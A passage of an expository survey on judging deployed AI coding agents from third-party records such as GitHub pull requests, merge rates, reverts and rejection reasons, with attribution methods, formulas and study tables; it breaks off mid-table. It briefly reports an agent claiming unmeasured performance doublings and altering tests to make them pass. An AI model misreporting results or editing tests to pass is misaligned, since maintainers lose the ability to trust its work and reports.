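# Evaluating deployed AI agents from third-party records

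## What third-party records are and how they can measure an agent

A third-party record is a trace of an AI agent's work, or of how other people received that work, kept by someone other than the agent's developer or an evaluator for their own purposes. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools or acting on outside systems. Agents now write code for software projects, edit wikis and deal with customers, and the organisations that receive this work record what happens to it, such as when a project accepts a change, a moderator blocks an account or a cardholder disputes a charge. Researchers have started to use these records to judge how well agents perform and behave. Nobody made the records for that purpose, so it takes some work to establish when they can support such judgements.

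Most of the evidence comes from software development, where both the work and people's responses to it are often public. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) collects 456,535 contributions that five coding agents made to projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code, by June 2025.

### One pull request

A developer on the team behind .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, found a bug in the code that decodes Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. If the input contained spaces and little memory was reserved for the result, the code wrongly reported that the result would not fit. The developer opened an issue, an entry in the project's public list of bugs and requests, describing the bug and how to reproduce it. A few minutes later a colleague, Stephen Toub, assigned the issue to GitHub's Copilot coding agent. Toub described this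 in a March 2026 post for Microsoft about ten months of working with the agent.

The agent found where a condition was missing, wrote a fix with a few tests, and submitted both as a pull request (PR), a proposed change to a project's code that others review before it is accepted. A PR contains one or more commits (saved sets of edits), a description, and a discussion thread. This project runs automated tests on changes across dozens of configurations, a practice called continuous integration, and an AI reviewer comments on every PR. The maintainers, who have the authority to accept or refuse changes, asked for more tests. The agent added them, and the PR was merged, which means the change was added to the project's code.

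The developer who had reported the bug then realised it had other variants, reopened the issue and submitted another PR. The agent's fix was correct but covered only the reported case, and the new PR left it unchanged.

The last step of the path is hypothetical, because nothing in Toub's account suggests that anyone undid this fix. If the fix had broken other programs, a maintainer could have reverted it, which means undoing an accepted change with a later one. GitHub's *Introducing the Revert Button* describes the usual mechanism, in which clicking a button on the merged PR prepares a new PR that removes the changes.

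| Record | Who makes it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The developer who met the bug | Getting the bug fixed |
| Commits and description | The agent | Delivering the change and explaining it |
| Test log | The project's servers | Keeping broken code out |
| Review comments | Maintainers and an AI reviewer | Getting the change into acceptable shape |
| Merge entry | GitHub, when a maintainer accepts | Keeping the project's history |
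| Follow-up PR | The developer who met the bug | Fixing the remaining variants |
| Revert (hypothetical) | A maintainer | Restoring a version that works |

The people in the middle column wrote down what their own tasks required, so their records may lack what someone would later need to grade Copilot. For example, in a forum thread titled *What to do if your merged PR got reverted?*, a contributor to PyTorch, a machine-learning library, complained that reverts there gave outsiders no reason, only what looked like internal Meta ticket numbers, which were useful to engineers who could open the tickets.

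### What counts as a third-party record

Under a strict definition, the Base64 records are not third-party records, because Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes the agent, and also employs the maintainers who judged it. The same entries would qualify in a project with no tie to the agent's developer. Toub's figures do at least come from public pages, so an outsider can recount them.

A curated benchmark differs in who chooses the cases. It is a fixed set of tasks, chosen in advance and scored by a set rule. SWE-bench, the best-known one for coding agents, takes real GitHub issues from Python projects and uses tests to check whether a model has resolved them. The Base64 bug would have suited such a benchmark well enough, but a test suite would then have given the verdict, and no maintainer would have asked for more tests. (METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had maintainers review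 benchmark solutions to compare the two kinds of verdict.)

The developer's usage logs contain far more than any outsider can see. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that the deployer, the organisation that runs an agent and offers it to users, can generally see all of the agent's outputs, while the provider of an outside service sees only what reaches that service. For example, a software project receives the finished pull request but not the attempts that the user discarded. But the logs tend to stop when the recipient takes over, and the deployer decides who may read them.

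Reports that an evaluator or vendor solicits from users, such as star ratings and survey answers, also fall outside the definition, because their purpose is evaluation. A customer's dispute of a charge is a third-party record, because the customer files it to get money back.

Four kinds of record matter most:

- **Review decisions.** Someone with authority accepts or refuses a piece of work. On GitHub the outcome is easy to extract: Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, count a PR as merged if it has a merge time, as closed without merging if it has only a closing time, and otherwise as open.
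- **Reverts and later fixes.** Someone undoes or repairs work after its acceptance, usually because a fault has come to light, though sometimes because the project has changed direction.
- **Moderation actions.** A platform removes a post, undoes an edit or blocks an account for breaking its rules. Wikis are the most open case, since they keep the history of each page.
- **Disputes and claims.** A customer contests a charge, complains to a company or regulator, or claims on an insurance policy. Money is at stake here, and the two sides often disagree about what happened.

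### What records offer and what they cost

Social scientists have long faced a similar trade-off. In *Unobtrusive Measures* (1966), Eugene Webb, Donald Campbell, Richard Schwartz and Lee Sechrest urged their colleagues to rely less on interviews and questionnaires, because people change their answers and behaviour when they know they are being studied. They collected measures that avoid this problem, such as the wear on a museum's floor tiles, which showed which exhibit was most popular. They also warned that archives can mislead because some events are never recorded (selective deposit) and some records do not last (selective survival). Matthew Salganik's *Bit by Bit* (2018) extended the argument to digital traces, the "found data" that companies and governments accumulate in the course of business. These data are plentiful, and people rarely alter their behaviour to suit the researcher,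 but the data are also incomplete and unrepresentative, and they drift as the users and the system change.

All of this also applies to agents. An agent that can tell a test from a real task might behave differently in the two, and a pull request to a working project is a real task. Toub's project underlies software that millions of developers use, so its maintainers have good reason to review pull requests closely. There are also many such records, and outsiders can often study them without permission from the agent's developer.

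Analysts don't control what third-party records contain, and even a large dataset can consist mostly of one agent's work. OpenAI's Codex accounts for 411,621 of the pull requests that Li and colleagues collected, about 90%, although it launched in May 2025, only weeks before the collection ended. An average over the whole dataset is therefore close to an average for Codex in its first weeks. When they kept only popular projects, those with at least 500 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), 7,122 pull requests remained, under 2% of the total, and Codex's share dropped to 38%. Two analysts using the same data could make different but defensible choices about which projects to include, and so describe quite different mixtures of agents.

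Comparisons with people have the same problem. Toub reports that maintainers merged 67.9% of the agent's decided PRs, against 87.1% for Microsoft staff and 79.7% for outside contributors. But staff chose which tasks to give the agent, and those tasks were more narrowly bounded than the ones they took on themselves. Toub therefore advises treating the figures as directional rather than as a precise benchmark. That advice seems right, and it applies to most raw merge rates.

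### Three claims a record might support

A measure has construct validity if it captures what its users say it captures. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl worked out the idea in 1955 for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. An agent's competence is also such a trait, so anyone who infers it from an observable event, such as a merge, needs to argue that the event reflects competence.

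*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars to show how an argument from records to performance can fail. California required companies testing such cars to report their mileage and every disengagement, the moments when automated driving gave way to a human driver. The results were a poor basis for ranking the companies, as readers were tempted to do, because each company chose its own roads and testing strategy. A low rate might reflect a good system or an easy route. Crash reports have the further weakness that a count of crashes means little without the number of miles driven. All these reports come from the companies themselves, so they are compliance records rather than third-party ones, but third-party records leave the same gap between a recorded event and a claim about performance.

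As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract". Before using the data, the evaluator writes down the capability being evaluated, the outcome that stands for it, the opportunities for that outcome to occur, the conditions of use, how the data were produced, and what is being compared. They offer this as a concept and have not tested it. Its main advantage is that it makes the evaluator start with the claim, since "performance" tends to cover at least three different claims about agents.

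Merges are some evidence that *the agent is competent*, meaning that it can do this sort of task well, but they also reflect what other people contributed. Human developers had pushed their own commits to 280 of the 535 Copilot PRs that Toub's project merged. The merge rate also rose from 38.1% before the team first adjusted the agent's setup to 69% afterwards. At the start, a firewall had kept the agent from downloading what it needed to build the code, and nobody had written instructions for it. An agent that cannot compile its own code will look incompetent in the record whatever its abilities. Toub attributes the increase to the better setup, but the early sample was small, and the models and the choice of tasks changed over the same months, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

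*The work was useful to the recipient.* Work can be useful even if it is not accepted. In another case, Toub asked the agent to make .NET reject certain odd search patterns that it had previously allowed. The agent made the change cleanly and in the right places, but it had to alter some tests to get them to pass. Toub saw from those alterations that the old behaviour had been deliberate, and closed both the PR and the issue. Toub estimated that the exercise saved several hours of investigation, though merge statistics count it as a failure.

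*The agent kept to the rules.* Toub's project rejects any change meant to improve speed unless it comes with measurements, whoever wrote it. The agent has sometimes claimed that a change doubled performance without measuring anything. That would break the rule even if the code were twice as fast, and an analyst would find the breach, if at all, in the review comments rather than the merge entry. Moderation records show more directly whether an agent kept the rules, but they include only the breaches that someone noticed and acted on.

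A merge rate combines all three. To draw conclusions about one of them, an analyst has to choose a record that it affects and then account for everything else that affects that record.

### From the work to the analyst

Between the agent's work and the analyst's conclusion lie several steps, and error can enter at each. For a piece of work $i$:

1. The agent does the work, which has some true quality $Q_i$, in whichever of the three senses the analyst cares about.
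2. Someone, or some marker such as an account name, attributes the work to the agent.
3. The agent or its user submits the work, or does not. Write $S_i = 1$ if it enters the record and $S_i = 0$ if it never does.
4. A reviewer decides. Write $D_i = 1$ for acceptance and $D_i = 0$ for refusal.
5. Accepted work meets its later fate. Write $Y_i = 1$ if someone reverts or repairs it within a set period, and $Y_i = 0$ otherwise.
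6. An analyst collects the entries and computes an outcome measure, the recorded quantity that is to stand for $Q$.

The process itself leaves some of these values missing. An open PR has no $D$ yet. Toub's 67.9% leaves out the 90 Copilot PRs that were still open, and counting them lowers the merged share to 60.9%. $Y$ exists only where $D = 1$, because nobody finds out how refused work would have fared. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

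$Y$ also depends heavily on its definition. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 merged agent PRs for 30 days each. In 22.9% of cases, a later fix touched at least one of the same files. In only 4.5% did the later PR repair something the agent's PR had introduced, as judged by hand for a sample and by a language model for the rest. The follow-up to the Base64 fix would probably count only under the looser definition, since it extended the agent's work without correcting it.

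The step from $Q$ to $D$ can be put in a formula. Let work be simply good ($Q = 1$) or bad ($Q = 0$), and let $q$ be the share of submitted work that is good. Reviewers accept a share $a$ of the good work and a share $b$ of the bad. The merge rate $m$ is then

$$m = P(D=1 \mid S=1) = qa + (1-q)b.$$

Suppose that 60% of one agent's submissions are good, and that its reviewers accept 90% of good work and 30% of bad. Its merge rate is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 66\%$. A second agent does better work, 70% of it good, but has stricter reviewers, who accept 80% of good work and 10% of bad. Its merge rate is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 59\%$, which is lower than the first agent's even though more of its work is good.

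There is evidence that $a$ and $b$ vary in this way. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' attempts to fix performance problems, found that the strongest correlate of a merge was how the same project had treated agents' PRs before. The value of $a$ is also not close to 1. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected agent PRs and found a clear failure by the agent in only 126. Another 110 were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 117 had no visible reason.

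With $a$ and $b$ in hand, an analyst could turn the formula round and recover the quality of the submitted work:

$$q = \frac{m - b}{a - b}.$$

The merge record supplies only $m$. Estimating the other two requires an audit sample, a random subset of cases that someone carefully judges again. Even then, $q$ describes only the work that entered the record, so an agent will look better than it is if its user discards bad attempts before they are recorded.

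The formula also depends on the analyst knowing who did which work. Toub mentions that most of the PRs now submitted under Toub's own name also involve substantial help from AI, but the project's statistics count them as human.

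## Identifying which work an agent did

Measuring an agent's merge rate requires a list of the pull requests it made. Researchers compile these lists from marks that agents leave on their work and usually count everything without a mark as human. This method misclassifies some work in both groups, and the errors in the human group are harder to find.

### The marks agents leave

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, catalogued these marks for agents on GitHub. An agent can leave them at several points on the way to a pull request:

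1. **Branch name.** The agent works on a branch, a separate line of edits to the project. Some agents start the branch's name with their own, as in `codex/fix-login`.
2. **Commit signature.** When the agent saves its edits, it may sign the commit as author. More often it adds a "Co-authored-by" line to the message and leaves its user as the main author.
3. **Account.** Some agents open the pull request from a bot account of their own, others from the user's account.
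4. **Disclosure.** The description may include a line such as "Generated with Claude Code", or someone may attach a label.

Researchers turn each mark of agent work into a search query, read some of the matches, and drop queries that return too much human work. A bot account is the most reliable mark because it doesn't depend on the pull request's text. Searching for voluntary disclosures finds very little agent work. In October 2025, a GitHub search for the general label "ai-generated" returned about 1,900 matches, compared with 2.3 million for the label "codex".

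Many projects also contain instruction files for agents, such as CLAUDE.md. These show that somebody set up an agent, but not which changes the agent made.

### How AIDev finds agent work

Dozens of studies use AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues introduced in 2025. It covers work by five agents, each identified by one main mark.

| Agent | Mark | Pull requests by 22 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
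| OpenAI Codex | Branch name starting with `codex/` | 411,621 |
| Devin | Bot account `devin-ai-integration` | 24,893 |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name starting with `copilot/`, and the account name "copilot" | 16,531 |
| Cursor | Branch name starting with `cursor/` | 1,981 |
| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 1,509 |

Each search also has a start date, at or near the agent's launch if the launch date is known, so a branch that someone happened to name `codex/` in 2024 would not count.

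*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) reports that the total grew from about 456,000 pull requests to 932,791 by 1 August 2025, less than six weeks after the counts in the table. These 932,791 pull requests are spread across 116,211 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and history). Most studies use only the 33,596 pull requests from the 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, because only these come with review comments, commits and full timelines.

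Even "the popular subset" can mean different things. AIDev's first version used a threshold of 500 stars. Peralta and colleagues applied the same threshold to later data and got 11,048 agent pull requests, over 50% more than the first version, although they counted only those that maintainers had merged or closed. AIDev's human comparison set has 6,618 pull requests, all from repositories with more than 500 stars, so comparing it with the whole 100-star agent subset also means comparing different projects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues avoided this by applying the 500-star threshold to both groups and comparing them within the same repositories.

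The choice of marks also affects which agents appear at all. Claude Code has the fewest pull requests in the table, yet Robbes and colleagues found in October 2025 that it was the most widely adopted agent, with about 2.7 million matches for its co-author address in commits. It left marks mostly in commits because its standard workflow did not include pull requests until the end of September 2025. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, also criticizes methods that track only pull requests from bot accounts. AIDev's mix of agents reflects the spring and summer of 2025. By late October 2026, the public tracker Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) counted nearly five times as many pull requests for Claude Code as for Codex, though its Codex figure is an estimate.

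### Agent work without a mark

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Much?* that users can switch off all the traces agents leave in commits and change the prefix Codex gives its branches. Some projects' instruction files tell agents never to sign commits. In studying adoption, the researchers found that more than 40% of projects with some trace of an agent had none in their commits. Some of those projects may have set up an agent and never used it, so the figure doesn't measure hidden work, but it does show that commit signatures often can't establish whether a project used an agent.

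A developer can also run an agent on their own computer and submit the result from their own account. If the agent doesn't sign its work, the pull request looks like any other from that developer, and researchers will count it as human. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) states the usual rule, which classifies a pull request as human if its author is not a bot and it shows none of the agents' marks.

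*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that at least 5% of AIDev's human pull requests disclose an agent's help. The share that had such help could be higher, since some people may not have disclosed it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) removed 1,044 pull requests from AIDev's human set after searching for bot accounts and for names such as Copilot and Claude. That number is larger partly because it includes ordinary bots, which follow fixed rules to submit routine changes.

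How much such errors matter depends on what a study counts. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) examined 200 pull requests from its human baseline and found that bots had opened 35 of them. But the study tracks lines of code, and bots had written only 676 of the baseline's 378,756 lines, so removing those lines changed almost nothing. In a study of merge rates, each pull request counts once, so the same bots would affect the result far more.

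Where marks are missing, writing style can help identify the agent. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) told agents apart with an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's identifications that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Separating agents from people is harder, and Ghaleb reached an F1 of 89% on that task after stripping out signatures and product names. Nearly all of the signal came from descriptions and commit messages rather than code, so a developer who rewrites the agent's description probably removes most of the evidence. The training data had problems too. The human examples came from AIDev's human set, which contains agent work. The agent examples came from pull requests whose users had left the marks in place, and people who hide an agent's involvement may well edit its prose too.

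### Mixed authorship and unnamed models

Even with a correct mark, an analyst can't tell how much of the work the agent did. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues traced the commits added between first submission and merge in pull requests where agents repaired earlier merged work. Agents wrote all of those commits in 76.4% of the pull requests. Someone else contributed to the rest, as people did to more than half of the merged Copilot pull requests in Toub's project. A dataset that sorts pull requests by who opened them credits the agent with everything in the ones it opened. Commit records can't fully separate the agent's work from a developer's either, because the developer may correct the agent's code before committing it.

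Studies also differ in what they count as an agent's work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) counts all pull requests that people created with an agent's help, and finds them by the phrase "Generated with Claude Code". Pull requests from Devin's bot account usually involve more delegation, so differences between the two groups may reflect how people used the tools.

Most marks name a product, such as Copilot or Cursor, but not the language model running inside it, although Robbes and colleagues did find about 11,200 matches for "Gemini 2.5 Pro" as a commit author or co-author. Vendors often replace the models in their products, and some let users choose among several. A year's merge rate for Cursor is therefore an average over an unknown mixture of models. If it rises, you can't tell from the record whether the models improved or users switched to a better one.

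### What mislabelled work does to a comparison

Suppose maintainers merge 60% of agents' pull requests and 75% of people's. Suppose also that a fifth of the work labelled human is really undisclosed agent work, with the same 60% merge rate. The labelled human rate is then

$$0.8 \times 75\% + 0.2 \times 60\% = 72\%,$$

and the gap between the groups shrinks from 15 points to 12.

More generally, let $h$ and $a$ be the true merge rates for people and agents. Let $c$ be the share of human-labelled work that agents did, and $d$ the share of agent-labelled work that people did. If mislabelled work merges at the same rate as the rest of its kind, then

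$$\text{observed gap} = (1 - c - d)(h - a).$$

Both kinds of error make the groups look more alike. An analyst who knew $c$ and $d$ could correct for this by dividing, which in the example gives $12 / 0.8 = 15$ points.

However, the assumption of equal rates is doubtful. People who submit an agent's work under their own names may check it more carefully, and reviewers may trust a familiar name. If the hidden work merged at 90%, the merge rate for work labelled human would be 78% and the gap would grow to 18 points. If it were hasty and merged at 30%, the gap would fall to 6 points. Hidden agent work can therefore distort a comparison in either direction.

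*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* handles this with a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates a result under different assumptions. Its measure is the modification rate, $MR$, which concerns later changes to the code, and it adjusts the human figure to

$$MR'_{\text{human}} = (1-c)\,MR_{\text{human}} + c\,MR_{\text{hidden}}.$$

Because hidden work has its own rate here, an analyst can try several values of both $c$ and $MR_{\text{hidden}}$ and see whether the conclusion holds. That seems better than picking one value for each, since nobody has a good estimate of either.

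### When agents start 40% of pull requests

According to GitHub's yearly activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts the number of these pull requests at 110 million in September, about six times the number in March.

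Those figures also imply that the number of pull requests GitHub did not credit to agents grew by very roughly three-quarters in six months, because the agents' count rose sixfold while their share rose only from 17% to a little over 40%. New users and ordinary bots could account for some of that growth, but some of it was probably undisclosed agent work.

Outsiders can see less of agents' work. Amplifying found agents' marks on 32.5% of the public pull requests it sampled up to 27 September. The two figures are compatible because an agent can write a first draft without leaving a mark, and because GitHub's totals generally include private repositories, which outsiders cannot search. Public records therefore cover only part of what agents do, and merge rates from open-source projects may not apply to companies' private code.

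Unmarked work was a reasonable human baseline when agents were rare and people did nearly all of it. A recent baseline free of AI-assisted work is now hard to find. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* uses the term "standard developer workflow baseline", which is more accurate because the comparison is between marked agent work and ordinary development, some of it done with AI help. This comparison can, for instance, help a maintainer decide whether marked pull requests need extra review, but it doesn't show how agents compare with people working without AI.

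*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* suggests using data from before agents existed as a human baseline. Its labels would be reliable, but the projects were younger then and their reviewers were not yet receiving large numbers of agent submissions. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* matched Claude Code pull requests with human ones by the same developers in the same repositories, and searched further back in time when it found too few matches. It still dropped 176 of its 743 agent pull requests for lack of a match. This design removes differences between developers, but a developer who discloses Claude Code in one pull request may have used it without saying so in another, so the older matches are probably more reliably human.

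### Agent identifiers

Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if agents reliably identified themselves. Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which would indicate whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and, if so, which one. For example, an agent might send an ID with each request to an outside service. Watermarks in text or images have a similar purpose, but an identifier would also cover actions, such as opening a pull request. The identifier would have to include the model version as well as the product to be of much use in evaluation.

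Today's co-author line is a crude identifier, and a better one may have some of the same weaknesses. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can attach an ID to everything the agent sends out, but someone who runs an agent on their own hardware may be able to remove the ID. If a developer copies an agent's code into a commit and submits it personally, GitHub receives an ordinary request from a person, without an agent ID. Agents can also start other agents, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody has a method for detecting this, so one ID could cover the work of several systems.

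Identifiers would also expose information about how people use agents, and whoever controlled that information could gain power from it. Chan and colleagues discuss both concerns and call for more study of identifiers before anyone adopts them. For an evaluator, the main limitation is that identifiers would improve the list of agent work more than the list of human work. People who now submit an agent's code as their own could keep doing so, so a study with a human baseline would still need an estimate of $c$.

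## What a merge or a rejection says about the agent

The simplest measure to take from an agent's PRs is the share that projects merged. Published rates for coding agents run from under half to over four fifths, partly because researchers count differently and study different projects. A merge rate also counts every merge as the agent's success and every rejection as its failure. Researchers who read the discussions behind these decisions found many cases where that was wrong.

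### Three merge-rate studies

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* covers Claude Code's first two months, up to 30 April 2025. It examines 567 agent PRs submitted to 157 projects with at least 10 stars. The projects merged 83.8% of these PRs, compared with 91.0% of the matched human PRs.

Of the merged agent PRs, 54.9% were merged without revision, close to the 58.5% for human PRs. A PR counts as unrevised if it had only one commit when the project merged it. This test is rough because it misses any corrections the developer made before that commit, and because later commits don't always come from a person. Claude co-authored revisions in 41% of the revised PRs.

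*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid et al., 2026) used the 33,596 PRs from AIDev's more popular repositories. Projects had merged 71.5% of them. The rate was 84% for documentation and 55% for performance work, which had the lowest rate of the main task types.

The most recent comparison covers only performance work. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) collected PRs up to 1 June 2026 from the same 2,807 repositories that AIDev uses. They took 1,130 agent PRs and, for each week, an equal number of human PRs with no visible signs of AI help. Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' PRs and 73.3% of the humans'. However, they did not match the two groups within repositories, so the agents may have submitted more of their work to strict projects.

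### Why the rates differ

One reason is that Ehsani and colleagues counted open PRs in the total, while *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) left them out. The two studies imply the same number of merges for each agent, so the first two columns below differ only in the denominator. The third column comes from Peralta and colleagues, who left out open PRs, smaller projects and PRs that only bots had reviewed.

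| Agent | All PRs, over 100 stars (Ehsani and colleagues) | Closed PRs, over 100 stars (Nakashima and colleagues) | Closed PRs, at least 500 stars (Peralta and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 85.8% | 71.0% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.6% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 55.0% | 58.7% |

Copilot is 11 points behind Devin in the first column, level with it in the second and 5 points ahead in the third. About 22% of Copilot's PRs were still open, compared with 3% of Devin's. Devin often closes its own PRs after a week without activity. A PR that would stay open under Copilot can therefore count as a rejection under Devin, and neither way of counting treats the two agents alike.

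The choice of projects matters at least as much. Excluding open PRs, Claude Code's merge rate was 83.8% in projects with at least 10 stars, 71.3% above 100 stars and 61.0% above 500. Popular projects may well be stricter, but the samples also differ in other ways. The 10-star study kept only developers with enough other PRs in the same project, so the maintainers probably knew many of them. That would help their PRs get merged, since attributes of the submitter dominated merge outcomes, for people and agents alike, across the 40,214 PRs studied in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026).

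Pooling PRs from different projects can even reverse a comparison between agents and humans. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined PRs to the files that configure servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of undisclosed agent PRs and 78.9% of human ones. But within the same repository, after adjusting for size, tool and month, the merge rate was 4 percentage points lower for the ag
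PRs than for the human ones. The undisclosed agent PRs had evidently gone to projects that merge most of the PRs they receive.

The mix of tasks explains some of the rest. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) found that projects rejected 36.5% of agents' performance PRs and 22.7% of their other PRs. The 54.4% in Peng and colleagues' comparison is therefore roughly as expected for this kind of work, and is weak evidence of whether agents had become better or worse by 2026.

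### Why projects reject agents' work

Peralta and colleagues looked for the reasons behind the decisions. Of their 11,048 closed PRs, they excluded 1,249 that only bots had reviewed. They call the remaining 9,799 human-reviewed, which seems generous, since they also describe rejections in their sample that had no comments.

From these they drew 353 rejected and 364 merged PRs to read by hand. Two people independently coded each case from its comments, commits, automated test results and the way it closed. They agreed closely: Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.90 for rejections and 1.0 for merges. They sorted the rejections into the three groups mentioned earlier, using these criteria:

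- **Clear agent failure (35.7%).** Tests or other automated checks failed, or a reviewer wrote that the change did not work.
- **Workflow cause (31.2%).** The PR duplicated other work, a different change replaced it, nobody acted on it for some time, or someone had opened it only as a test.
- **No visible reason (33.1%).** The coders found nothing that explained the decision.

The reasons for rejection differed greatly between agents. Of Devin's 153 rejections, 24.2% were clear failures and 45.1% had workflow causes. Of Codex's 113 rejections, 47.8% were clear failures and 16.8% had workflow causes.

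Other researchers found an even higher share of unexplained rejections. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) read 306 rejected bug fixes and found no clear reason for 49.3%. Nakashima and colleagues found no feedback in 69.0% of agent rejections. They relied on the review discussion, whereas Peralta and colleagues also counted a failed test as a reason, which probably explains part of the difference.

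Rejection without feedback is also common when people submit the work. Nakashima and colleagues included 109 rejected human PRs, and 62.4% of those had no feedback. Peralta and colleagues had no human group, so their study can't show whether 35.7% is a high or low share of clear failures.

What counts as an agent failure also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. In 7.5% of the rejected bug fixes, the agent had crashed, become unreachable or produced erroneous output. Someone choosing a product would count a crash as a failure, but a researcher measuring how well the underlying model writes code might not.

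### Unexplained rejections

Peralta and colleagues write that rejections "substantially overstate agent error", because only 35.7% were clear failures. The true share could be anywhere from 35.7% to 68.8%, depending on how many of the unexplained rejections were also failures, which can't be determined from their data.

There is some evidence that many unexplained rejections are due to bad work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study that used a language model to classify rejections with review comments and found that functional failures were the main reason. Rejections without comments may differ, because a reviewer who finds a fault has a reason to comment.

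*Merged, Not Measured* offers more direct evidence, because its researchers ran the code. They sampled 30 rejected performance fixes whose PRs reported a measured improvement, and could run 23 of them. The claim held in 6 cases, held partly in 4 and failed in 13. One change to a database made a query run 80 times slower. Most rejections in the wider dataset gave no reason, so maintainers may often have rejected a fix rightly without recording why. But the test was small, with three runs per version, and an AI agent had to construct the workload for 16 of the 23 fixes.

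The same test showed that some rejected work was good. One rejected fix cut a program's chart redraws by a factor of 37. Such cases are the clearest examples of rejection without failure, but an analyst who looked only at the outcome would count them against the agent.

A rejection attributed to workflow can also reflect a failure by the agent. Maintainers sometimes replace an agent's PR because another version is better, and a PR may sit untouched for a week because its description is confusing or the change isn't worth reviewing. But some users open a PR just to see what the agent will do. Nakashima and colleagues found that 2.9% of rejected agent PRs were such experiments, and in those cases the agent may have done exactly what the user wanted.

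### Merges with help, and merges without checks

A merge can also mislead, because someone else may have finished the work. Peralta and colleagues found visible help from reviewers in 56 of the 364 merged PRs, or 15.4%. In half of these, a reviewer gave feedback and the agent revised its work. In the other half, a reviewer added commits before the merge. This help mostly supplied missing tests, settings for automated checks or project conventions, and seldom changed the core of the work.

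Another 79.1% of merges showed neither feedback followed by revisions nor commits from a reviewer, and the evidence for the remaining 5.5% was missing or ambiguous. Nearly all the visible help went to two agents:

| Agent | Merged PRs inspected | Agent revised after feedback | Reviewer added commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 49 | 13 | 16 |
| Devin | 107 | 14 | 11 |
| OpenAI Codex | 167 | 0 | 1 |
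| Cursor | 33 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The difference between Codex and Copilot may lie mainly in where people help the agent, so the public record doesn't establish that Codex needs almost no help. Codex PRs usually come from the user's own account, and the user can correct the code before opening one. Copilot opens PRs from a bot account and somebody else has to merge them, so more of the correction happens in public. *Merged, Not Measured* found that users merged their own agent's work in 81% of the merged Codex fixes, while someone else merged every Copilot fix where the researchers could identify who merged it.

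Needing a revision isn't much of a failure. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, 41.5% of merged human PRs had more than one commit. An agent that responds well to feedback may be more useful than one whose PRs are merged without being read. But if a reviewer has to rewrite the change, the merge reflects the reviewer's work more than the agent's.

A merge without visible help may also be one that nobody checked. On average, projects merged 34.5% of agent PRs and 30.5% of human PRs without human review, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026).

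*Merged, Not Measured* describes one such case in wavesurfer.js, a tool for displaying audio. The project's owner opened a Codex fix and merged it four minutes later without comment. The fix was meant to store a sound's frequency data so that zooming would not recompute them. But the code never set the field it used to recognise stored data, so zooming still recomputed them.

The researchers also re-ran 30 merged fixes. Of these, 18 delivered what they promised, 3 fell short of their claims and 9 brought no significant gain or made things slower. In 14 cases, the new code also behaved differently from the old on inputs the tests did not cover. The researchers had chosen fixes that were practical to run and used stricter rules than for the rejected ones, so the two success rates aren't comparable. Still, a merge clearly did not guarantee that the fix worked, even before counting faults that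 surface later.

### Can outcomes rank agents?

Peralta and colleagues conclude that outcomes alone are an unreliable indicator of agent performance. The stronger evidence for this is that the proportion of misleading rejections differs between agents. If it were the same for every agent, merge rates could still put the agents in the right order, even with many misleading rejections. Devin and Codex show how much these differences matter.

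Projects rejected 46.4% of Devin's PRs in the 9,799 and 29.0% of Codex's. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the hand-coded sample gives an estimate of what happened to every 100 closed PRs:

| Outcome per 100 closed PRs | Devin | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 54 | 71 |
| Rejected, clear agent failure | 11 | 14 |
| Rejected, workflow cause | 21 | 5 |
| Rejected, no visible reason | 14 | 10 |

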